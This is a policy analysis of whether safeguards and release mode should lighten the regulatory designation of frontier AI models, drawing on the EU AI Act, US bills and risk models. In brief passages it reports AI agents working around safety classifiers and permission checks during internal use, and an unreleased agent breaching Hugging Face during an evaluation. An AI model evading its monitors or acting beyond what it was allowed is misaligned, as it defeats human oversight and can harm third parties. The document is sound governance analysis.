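# Whether safeguards and release mode should lower an AI model's regulatory designation

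## How AI models are designated, safeguarded and released

Several jurisdictions place extra legal duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, reporting serious incidents and guarding the model against theft. Such a law needs a rule for deciding which models it covers. A model's designation is the class that this rule assigns to the model or its developer, and its obligations are the duties that follow. Lawmakers have often used a compute trigger, which designates a model once its training exceeds a set number of arithmetic operations. Developers also add safeguards (measures that make harm from a model less likely or less severe) and choose a release mode, ranging from use inside the company to free download by the public. Neither choice lowers the number of training operations. Whether either should still lead to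 a lighter designation, or to lighter obligations under the same designation, is an open question in AI policy.

On 1 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable became generally available, while Mythos went only to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic calls the two "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". Its *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanies the release, describes them more exactly as two configurations "sharing identical model weights". Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model adjusts during training to store what it learns.

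The two configurations offer users very different capabilities. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 trials on a test built from known Firefox crashes, though the test left out the browser's process sandbox and some of its other defences. Fable 5.1 blocks such requests and, on most interfaces, passes them to the older, less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8. That conclusion depends on users not bypassing the safeguards, and Anthropic describes bypassing them as "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

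Both configurations have the same weights, so the same computation produced them. A rule that designates models by training compute therefore designates both or neither. The same was true of their predecessors in June, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described as one underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas for a small group of users.

### Why regulators count computation

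Training compute is the total number of operations that a computer performs in order to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication, say, of two numbers with a decimal point. The unit measures an amount of work, and it is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures the speed of a chip. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the amount to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a worked case. One Nvidia A100 chip, at its rated 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that rate roughly 53,000 such chips would need a week to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk. (A United States order of 2023, since revoked, set reporting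 duties at 10²⁶.)

Developers can also estimate the figure before training starts. A standard approximation for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text comes out at about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nothing in the formula refers to who may use the model or what it refuses to do. Extra training to make a model refuse harmful requests can only add operations.

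Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for using training compute as a first filter. Empirical scaling laws link more training compute to lower error rates, and models with lower error rates tend to be more capable. A developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold will therefore generally end up with a weaker model, which discourages evasion. Training compute also rises with spending, so a threshold keeps small companies and universities out of scope. At Heim and Koessler's rather optimistic 2024 prices for renting chips, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million. A regulator who wants the weights secured during training needs to know which models to worry about before anyone can test them. Heim and Koessler reject capability tests and user numbers as first filters partly because both become available too late. The same is true of deployment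 safeguards, because nobody can test how well they work on a model that does not yet exist.

Their last argument is that outsiders can check how much computing power a developer used. Companies that rent out computing power can measure a customer's use without seeing the customer's data or designs. So far this is mostly theoretical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of existing regimes, found that none had an independent technical mechanism for verifying that reported training compute was accurate or that developers had disclosed all relevant runs.

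Even those who defend using compute as a trigger call it an imperfect proxy for risk. Compute correlates with error rate, error rate with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which the research group Epoch AI wrote with contributors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, gives the example of two earlier OpenAI models. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of hard science questions, while o1-high, which Epoch believes OpenAI built from GPT-4o by adding less than 10% more compute for reasoning training, scored 77%. A developer can also train a small model to imitate a large one, and the usual count leaves out the compute used to train the large one. Models far below any plausible trigger can also pose risks. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least,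 it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. But *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute needed for several harmful campaigns with that needed for ordinary academic and business work, and found that lowering the trigger enough to block the campaigns would disrupt much of the legitimate work.

Researchers draw different conclusions from these weaknesses. Sara Hooker, whose critique Cohere (2024) published, doubts that a given level of compute marks any change in a model's risk. Heim and Koessler would keep the compute threshold but limit its role. They argue that crossing it should bring a model to the regulator's attention and oblige the developer to study its risks, while tests of the model's capabilities should determine most of the protective measures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that compute should never define the conditions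 under which a risky activity may go ahead. Safeguards and release mode mainly affect the last link of the chain, between a model's capabilities and the harm that follows, and training compute is least informative about that link.

### Where safeguards act

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts safeguards by stage: those developers apply while building a model, those they run while people use it, and tools for monitoring the wider ecosystem afterwards. For designation, it helps to sort them by where they act, because that determines whether a safeguard remains in place once the weights leave the developer's control.

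| Safeguard | Where it acts | If the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | On the text, before the model exists | Largely survives, since the model never learned the material |
| Refusal training | In the weights | Leaves with the weights, but further training can remove it |
| Input and output classifiers | On the servers that run the model | Disappear unless whoever runs the copy also runs them |
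| Account checks and monitoring | At the point of access | Do not reach downloaded copies |
| Weight security | On the developer's storage and networks | Loses its purpose |
| Limits on internal use | Inside the developer's company | Bind only the developer's own staff and systems |

Data filtering removes hazardous material, such as detailed virology, from a model's training text. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks it among the most durable defences available, citing studies in which filtered models kept their unrelated abilities and resisted later harmful training far better than models given safeguards only after training. However, a filtered model can still use the missing information if someone supplies it through a search tool, and researchers do not yet know reliably which texts produce which abilities.

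Refusal training comes later, when the developer teaches a finished model to decline certain requests. It changes how the model responds but mostly leaves the underlying knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an experimental study of data filtering, reports that techniques applied at this stage typically fail to remove unwanted knowledge thoroughly. Both Claude configurations have some refusal training. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

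Classifiers are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. In Fable 5.1, the cyber screening has two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, checks all traffic and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A second language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the exchange. Such screening also catches legitimate work. Anthropic says its newest cyber safeguards cut these false alarms by 60%, but Fable 5.1 still blocks professionals who test networks for weaknesses, who are among the intended users of the Mythos configuration.

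Developers check accounts to establish who is using a model, and they monitor requests for patterns that span many of them. Monitoring is partly meant to catch distillation, in which someone uses thousands of fake accounts to collect a model's answers and trains a copy on them. Anthropic treats distillation as a safety problem because the copy may have none of the original's safeguards. Weight security addresses a more direct way to get a copy, which is to steal the model itself.

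Limits on internal use, such as permission checks on an AI agent's actions, restrict what the developer's own staff and automated systems may do with a model, including models never released to the public. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. Customer vetting would not have prevented these cases because no outside customer was involved.

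### Release modes

The most closed release mode is internal use, in which the developer keeps the weights and the model has no outside users. The developer may still use the model heavily, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 in its own research and engineering before release.

When a developer releases a model through an application programming interface (API), users send requests to the developer's or a cloud partner's servers and get answers back, but never receive the model's weights. Fable 5.1 is available to the public this way and through Anthropic's own apps. The developer can tighten a classifier or close an account at any time, and the change applies from the next request.

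Under tiered access, vetted users get capabilities that the public version refuses or lacks. At launch, Anthropic had opened Mythos 5.1 only to a set of organisations in the United States. Outsiders cannot always tell how much vetted users are permitted to do. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" and in another as having "no safeguards", and the programme for life scientists lifts only the restrictions relevant to their field. Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is open to every Claude Enterprise customer, so thousands of people may benefit from the restricted configuration without being able to send it requests of their own choosing.

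In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the trained parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, change it and pass it on. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was trained with an estimated compute of more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A model trained with the same compute would cross the same threshold even if it never left its developer's servers. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, attributes this to current rules, which attach duties to the training run and treat the trained model as the thing to regulate. Platform-based controls lose force once people run a model on their own machines, although a company that hosts an open-weight model can still screen requests to its service.

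### Designation, obligations and liability

A proposal to "give credit for safeguards" can mean three different things, and an argument that works for one may fail for another.

Giving credit for safeguards can mean changing a model's designation, so that a model with strong safeguards falls into a lighter class or outside the law altogether. The result then depends largely on whether the law designates models or systems. Heim and Koessler use "model" for the weights and source code and "system" for everything around them, such as the API. By those definitions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model and two systems, so only a law that designates systems could treat them differently without stretching its own terms. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes that thresholds for misuse start from expected harm and take account of the conditions of release. Such a threshold could cover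 one of the two Claude configurations and not the other. Designation usually carries a duty to notify the regulator, so the regulator may lose track of a model that leaves the class unless another rule keeps it informed.

It can also mean lighter obligations with the designation unchanged. The regulator still knows about the model and the developer still has to assess it, but some duties are reduced or removed. Heim and Koessler suggest something similar when they say that developers may drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, but their reason is that tests might show the model to be less dangerous than its compute suggested, not that a dangerous model has good safeguards. Different obligations also address different risks. A thief would get the same weights whether the developer sold access under the name Fable or Mythos, so a duty to secure the weights has the same purpose in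 both cases, while a duty to screen users' requests might reasonably differ between them.

Safeguards can also matter after something has gone wrong, when a regulator or court decides on penalties and liability by looking at what the developer did and what it could have foreseen. Heim and Koessler hold that tort and criminal law should not depend on compute thresholds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats compute as only one indication of foreseeable harm, which a court might weigh alongside the model's capabilities, field of use and safeguards. Good safeguards could therefore help a developer in a lawsuit even if they did not affect its designation. But promises about safeguards can also count against the developer. Under American law, a public commitment to security testing may help create a duty of care, and a company that advertises protections it does not maintain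 may face a claim for false advertising.

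## What current laws count when they designate a model

The European Union classifies general-purpose models by what they can do and treats training compute as evidence of that. California and New York use compute and the developer's revenue. A developer cannot reach a lighter class in any of these places by adding safeguards, and release mode mostly affects when particular duties begin. Under a new European rule that applies from 2 December 2026, however, an image generator's safety measures can determine whether a company may lawfully sell it.

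### How the EU places a model in its heavier class

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market is a provider. Every provider of a general-purpose model has documentation and copyright duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, which alone enforces these duties, decides which models have systemic risk. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

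Release mode makes little difference to whether the Act applies. Its definition covers a general-purpose model "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", and recital 97 (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles) lists APIs, downloads and physical copies. The definition excludes models that are still in research or prototyping and have not reached the market. Under the same recital, developers who use their own model for purely internal processes are exempt on certain conditions, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. It is therefore unclear how far the Act applies to a powerful model that its developer never offers to anyone.

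Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider can contest this presumption, so compute serves as evidence that a model belongs in the class. The Commission does not tie "most advanced" to a fixed level and expects the standard to change as capabilities increase.

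Under *Article 52* of the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition, or after the provider learns that it will. Companies plan and reserve computing power before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total in advance and to notify if the estimate exceeds the threshold. In the notice, the provider gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains the method. A provider planning the 400-billion-parameter model described earlier, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have to notify around the start of training, when most of the model's safeguards do not yet exist. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep counting compute throughout the model's life, because further training adds to the total.

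The Commission treats all the work a provider does on a model after the main training run begins as part of the same model's lifecycle. On that reading, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share their weights, are a single model. Anthropic could add classifiers to one or remove them from the other without creating a second model.

### What a provider can argue

Under Article 52(2), a provider whose model is above the threshold can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". The Commission reads this exception narrowly. Because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, the provider usually has to show that its model lacks such capabilities, even though a strong set of classifiers could arguably count as a specific characteristic.

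All the evidence that the Commission describes in paragraphs 33 to 39 of the guidelines concerns capability. The provider should supply benchmark results, either achieved or forecast. The Commission strongly advises adding anything else that bears on the question:

- the model's architecture, number of parameters and number of training examples;
- the methods of selecting and processing data, and of training;
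- the kinds of input and output, and the tools the model is likely to use;
- the context length, which is how much text the model can handle at once.

The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A model just above 10²⁵ FLOP whose scores are below those of the leading models has a better case for rebutting the presumption than one trained with ten times as much compute. The provider carries the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

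Data filtering is the one kind of safeguard that fits this list, because it is a way of selecting data and it reduces what a model can do. But filtering out virology data removes only a narrow ability, and the Act compares the model with the most advanced ones, which it may otherwise equal. Filtering would probably help the provider only if it weakened the model more generally, which developers try to avoid. The list does not include refusal training, input and output classifiers or account checks, and paragraph 40 expressly rejects mitigations as a ground for leaving the class.

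Submitting arguments does not suspend the provider's obligations. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model counts as having belonged to the class since it first met the condition. If the Commission accepts them, the extra obligations end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

These guidelines still appear to be current. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) gives the publication date of the guidelines on general-purpose AI as 18 July 2026, but the Commission's document is dated 18 July 2025, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compared it with an earlier draft in August 2025. No revised text has turned up, so the 2026 date is probably a mistake rather than a sign of a revision.

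### Annex XIII and recital 110

The Commission can also put a model in the class on its own initiative, or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, even when training used less than 10²⁵ FLOP. It must conclude that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to the high-impact kind. Annex XIII lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data, measured for example in tokens;
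- training compute, in FLOP or inferred from the cost, time or energy of training;
- the kinds of input and output, and the state of the art for each kind;
- benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including how well the model adapts to new tasks, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use;
- impact on the EU's internal market through reach, which the annex presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
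- the number of registered end-users.

The annex's criteria do not include safeguards. Release mode matters only through its effect on reach, which the annex measures mainly by counting registered users. A model open to a few dozen vetted organisations would score low, but so might a widely used open-weight model, because people can download and share copies without registering with its developer. The count is therefore a poor indicator of how much control the developer keeps.

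A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider such a designation after six months, giving "objective, detailed and new reasons", but the Commission applies the same criteria again, so better classifiers would not obviously help. The Commission can amend Annex XIII by "specifying and updating" its criteria, but it is doubtful that this wording would allow a wholly new criterion on safeguards.

According to recital 110 of the EU AI Act, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and other factors also influence them, including "release and distribution strategies" and "the potential to remove guardrails". Recitals help interpret the articles but impose no duties, and neither phrase appears in Annex XIII. The recital mentions guardrails only as something people might remove, which is a reason to worry more about a model, so it offers little support for relaxing the rules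 on a model whose guardrails hold.

The two texts are easier to reconcile if release and guardrails belong to a later stage. Article 55 requires the provider of a designated model to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and an honest assessment has to consider who can get the model and how easily they can remove its protections. On this reading, capability and reach determine whether the provider has the duty, and release and guardrails affect what it must do to meet it. The Commission takes a similar approach to "high-risk" AI systems, which a separate part of the Act covers and which include systems for recruitment and border control. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines provide that human involvement does not affect a system's class, because it cannot change the purpose and area for which the provider intends the system. Human oversight is one of the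 duties that come with the class.

### The open-source exemption

Release mode lightens obligations in one case. A provider that releases an ordinary general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence need not prepare the technical documentation the Act requires for regulators and for companies building on the model. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, and must not monetise the model. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training content.

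The exemption rests on transparency, because documentation adds less when anyone can inspect an open model. It does not cover models with systemic risk because, according to recital 104, transparency and an open licence are not enough to excuse a provider from the obligations that such risk brings. Outsiders may learn a good deal from published weights, including outsiders who want to misuse them. Recital 112 adds that compliance measures may be harder to carry out after an open-source release, so early notice to the regulator matters more.

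Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is over the threshold, so releasing it openly would not exempt Meta from these documentation duties. The Act also has no stricter class for such a model. Downloadable and API-only models with systemic risk are in the same class, and the provider's own risk assessment has to account for the difference between them.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature first tried a stricter approach with SB 1047, which it passed in 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

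Newsom's complaint fairly describes how the bill selected models, but it does not support lowering a model's designation because of its safeguards. By "deployment setting" he meant the field in which someone uses a system, and a general-purpose model is used in thousands of fields at once. His reasoning would bring some small models into scope as readily as it would remove some large ones. The bill also gave safeguards a role after designation. It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and applying that test would have required assessing how well the model's protections worked.

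A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same compute figure. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and other material changes. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The trigger is still based on size, regardless of the deployment setting. The duties changed more than the trigger did, and are mainly about transparency.

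A developer that keeps a model to itself avoids having to publish a report on it, but avoids few other duties. The report is due before or when the developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and it must cover the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, whether through a public API or as downloadable weights. Even if a large developer hasn't released its latest model, it must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. Developers must also report serious incidents.

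New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same two figures of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has followed with SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as "closely related" statutes on frontier safety. Utah's HB 286 would have set the same limit of 10²⁶ operations and put the heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year, but it died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

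California and New York attach the heavier status to the company. A large developer's framework has to cover its frontier models generally, so the company would keep most of its duties even if one well-guarded model were moved out of scope. Revenue is somewhat related to release mode, since a company earns little from a model that it keeps to itself or gives away. But the $500 million test counts all the income of the company and its affiliates, including income unrelated to the model. Another California bill, SB 813, proposed rewarding safeguards through liability instead.

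### What the federal bills would count

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026, as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary arrangement for government access to new models before release and expressly rules out mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

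The most developed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January. The July text would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for frontier models, but Trahan is already rewriting it to let stronger state laws stand. Lau, Frame and colleagues wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. By the end of November, Trahan had published a summary of her version but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

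As introduced, the bill covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations. It adds two tiers based on the previous 36 months, one for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, and one for those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise these figures, but not lower them, so that they cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. The factors to weigh include more efficient algorithms and hardware, training costs and inflation, but safeguards are not among them. Even if the Under Secretary considered safeguards, a higher threshold would apply to every developer, so the Under Secretary could not use it to reward only the careful ones.

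Safeguards become relevant once a developer is in the top tier. A government-licensed independent organisation must then assess at least every six months whether the company's mitigations are adequate. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Better safeguards would make that test easier to meet, but would not exempt the company from the assessment, which also covers internal use.

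Release mode also affects a developer's duties under the bill, but not the model's tier. Publishing a model's weights counts as a "substantial modification" if doing so calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and the developer must then publish a new report. A developer that deploys a model confidentially for security reasons may delay publishing the report if it sends it to the Under Secretary.

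Other members of Congress would give release more weight. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. It would cover a system if training cost more than $100 million in computing and the operator earned at least $500 million from offering the system to others in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced the bill in response to an incident OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier, in which an autonomous agent breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The agent was using a model that OpenAI had not released, and the breach began during an internal evaluation. The bill would not cover such a model, because nobody outside the company could buy it.

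| Law or bill | What brings a developer into scope | Duties tied to deployment | Duties that do not wait for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations; heavier tier above $500 million revenue | Public report on the model | Safety framework, internal-use risk summaries, incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | The same two figures | Public report on the model | Safety framework, incident reports |
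| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Over 10²⁶ operations; two tiers by revenue and AI spending | Public report, which releasing the weights can trigger again | Framework, audits, registration, internal-use risk summaries, incident reports |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million in training compute; $500 million earned from the system | Shutdown capability, incident reports | None, since it covers only systems offered to others |

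The American AI Security Act, introduced in November by Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would require developers of covered models to give the National Security Agency access before release. MeriTalk reports that reviewers would look for capabilities useful in cyberattacks or in chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and that developers would hand over their deployment plans. Those plans would let officials consider safeguards and access when they recommend conditions for release. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would leave compute out of its definition of superintelligence. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists the definition's criteria, such as the ability to speed up AI research or to keep running when a human tries to shut it down.

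### A ban that turns on safety measures

The EU's new prohibition on "nudifier" tools gives safeguards a role they don't have in any of these laws. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 regulation amending the AI Act, bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or that, without consent, show an identifiable person's intimate parts or show the person in sexually explicit activity. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists this as the Act's ninth prohibited practice.

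Companies may not market a system for that purpose, and deployers may not use one for it. According to a legal update on Mondaq (2026), the ban also extends to marketing a system "without reasonable safety measures to prevent such creation". General-purpose image generators that nobody designed for abuse are therefore banned if they lack such measures. Of two products running on identical weights, one could be lawful and the other banned, which cannot happen under the systemic-risk rules.

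The ban can work this way partly because it applies to systems, including their filters, so a regulator does not have to treat the filters as properties of the weights. The harm is also narrow enough to test for. An examiner can try to make the product generate a defined kind of image and record how often it does. Systemic risk covers many kinds of harm, some of which have never occurred, and no comparable test exists for all of them together.

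The ban makes safety measures a minimum condition for entering the market. A provider with excellent filters may sell its product, but it still has every other duty that the Act imposes. The ban's effect will depend largely on what regulators and courts accept as "reasonable". They will have to decide how often a filter may fail before it is no longer reasonable, and whether a filter can qualify at all if users can delete it from a downloaded image generator.

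## Risk before safeguards and risk after them

Laws that designate models by compute or capability do not account for safeguards, but whether the European ban on nudifier tools applies depends on them. The first approach tracks inherent risk, the risk a model would pose with no safeguards. The ban is closer to tracking residual risk, the risk that remains given how well the safeguards work in practice, including when they fail.

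ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guideline for safety standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) adopt that definition and warn that capability tests alone cannot measure risk. A capability is something the model can do, such as writing a working exploit. Whether harm follows also depends on who wants an exploit, whether they can access the model and how well targets defend themselves.

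Capability, inherent risk and residual risk can therefore change separately. If a skilled criminal group takes an interest in a released model, the model's inherent risk rises even though its capabilities have not changed. If somebody publishes a new jailbreak, only the residual risk rises. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives both events as reasons to reconsider a model's class after release.

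An evaluator testing a model with "no safeguards" can switch off a classifier but cannot put back the virology papers that the developer filtered out of the training data. So in practice, the inherent risk of a filtered model is its risk after filtering. Guide 51 gives some support for treating filters and classifiers differently. It ranks safety built into a product's design above guards and protective devices, because even well-designed guards can fail and people can get round them. Ziosi and colleagues liken data filtering to built-in safety, though they doubt that developers can tell in advance how well it will work.

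### How much a safeguard removes

In the simplest case, one safeguard covers some of the ways a model could cause harm and none of the others. Then

residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − s × e),

where s is the share of inherent risk that passes through the channel the safeguard covers, and e is the share of that risk that the safeguard removes.

In an illustrative example, a model has 100 units of inherent risk. Misuse by the public accounts for 60 units (s = 0.6), stolen weights for 15, the developer's internal use for 15, and the training process for 10, since an agent in training might, for instance, act outside its test environment. A classifier on the public service removes 95% of the public misuse (e = 0.95). This leaves 43 units of risk, 3 from public misuse and 40 from everything else. The developer can truthfully report a 95% reduction in public misuse, but total risk has fallen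 by only 57%.

The table gives residual risk, out of the same 100 units, for other values of s and e.

| Share of risk in the covered channel (s) | Safeguard removes 50% of it | Removes 80% | Removes 95% | Removes 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 | 76 | 71.5 | 70.3 |
| 0.6 | 70 | 52 | 43 | 40.6 |
| 0.9 | 55 | 28 | 14.5 | 10.9 |

Improving a weak safeguard reduces risk considerably. With s at 0.6, raising effectiveness from 50% to 95% removes 27 units. Raising it from 95% to 99% removes only 2.4 more, and even a perfect classifier would leave 40. By then, increasing coverage reduces risk more. In the original example, one extra percentage point of effectiveness removes 0.6 units, while one extra point of coverage removes 0.95. A developer might increase coverage by applying the same screening to its own staff's use of the model. Publishing the weights would cut coverage sharply.

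In practice, the formula can overstate how much a safeguard reduces risk. A classifier that blocks 95% of harmful requests may remove less than 95% of the risk if the people who get through are the most skilled and would do the most damage. An attacker whom the public service turns away may try to steal the weights instead, which moves some of the risk from one channel to another.

### Which risk should decide the class

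The argument for designating models by residual risk is that the public bears this risk, so legal burdens should be proportionate to it. On this view, two models with the same abilities belong in different classes if one is well guarded and the other is not. Caputo and colleagues describe a scheme that defines tiers by expected harm and allows some mitigations to "push" a system into a lower tier. The developer would choose from a menu of measures with known costs and effects, and auditors or reporting would verify that these had reduced the risk enough. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposed scoring scheme for AI systems, also includes a residual-risk factor, which is high for systems without logging, human oversight or a fallback. That factor seems to depend more on whether such controls exist than on how well they work.

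The claim about what the public bears is sound if the estimate covers every source of risk. In the example, the relevant figure is 43 units, but a developer that counted only its public service would report 3. At present, developers mostly make the estimate themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's framework for giving too little detail on why its chosen safeguards would keep residual risk within tolerance. In other safety-critical industries, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a designated "risk owner" decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. An AI company that makes this decision accepts risk largely on behalf of other people. Caputo and colleagues want governments and public deliberation to settle how much risk is acceptable.

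Proportionality is a weaker ground for changing the class, because a regulator can adjust individual duties instead. The classifier in the example might justify lighter duties on public misuse, but moving the model to a lighter class could also relax the duty to secure its weights.

The first argument for designating a model by its inherent risk is that most safeguards do not exist when training begins. But nobody can measure inherent risk directly at that point either, so a regulator has to use a proxy, such as planned compute or a forecast of the model's abilities. Heim and Koessler prefer compute, though they accept that risk estimates reflect danger more accurately. Caputo and colleagues would assign a preliminary tier before training and revise that tier at later stages, but they note that reasoning techniques have made a model's final abilities harder to predict.

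Another argument for using inherent risk is that it changes less than residual risk, although it is not fixed. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can be equivalent to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, and new tools can make an old model more dangerous. These changes also affect residual risk, as do changes in the safeguards. A developer can loosen a classifier in an afternoon without changing the weights, so a class based on residual risk would need much closer monitoring.

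The last premise is that designating a model by its inherent risk does not assume its safeguards work. This is true, but the regulator must still assume that testers have found out what the model can do. A drawback of this caution is that a developer with excellent safeguards gets the same designation as one with none. Bank regulators accept a similar drawback when they designate the most important banks by the damage their failure would do, regardless of how likely failure is.

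The two arguments mostly concern different decisions. Inherent risk is the better guide to which developers a regulator should know about and examine, because the examination is how the regulator learns whether the safeguards work. Residual risk is more useful for deciding whether to release a model and which extra precautions it needs. Under established risk-management standards, Ziosi and colleagues explain, developers should reassess a product after adding mitigations and release it only if the remaining risk is acceptable. The safety commitments that 16 AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 allow for both measures. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) quote the companies' promise to define thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated", would be intolerable.

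Caputo and colleagues qualify their own scheme. They say that attackers can currently remove or bypass mitigations and that, as long as this is true, an extremely capable system may belong in an unacceptable tier whatever mitigations its developer adds.

### Testing with safeguards off and on

Evaluators switch safeguards off to learn what a model could do for someone who bypasses them or never faces them. When a model refuses a task, a tester cannot tell whether it would have been able to do it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of developers' policies by the evaluation group METR, therefore lists full elicitation, which means testing that does not underestimate a model's abilities, as a common aim.

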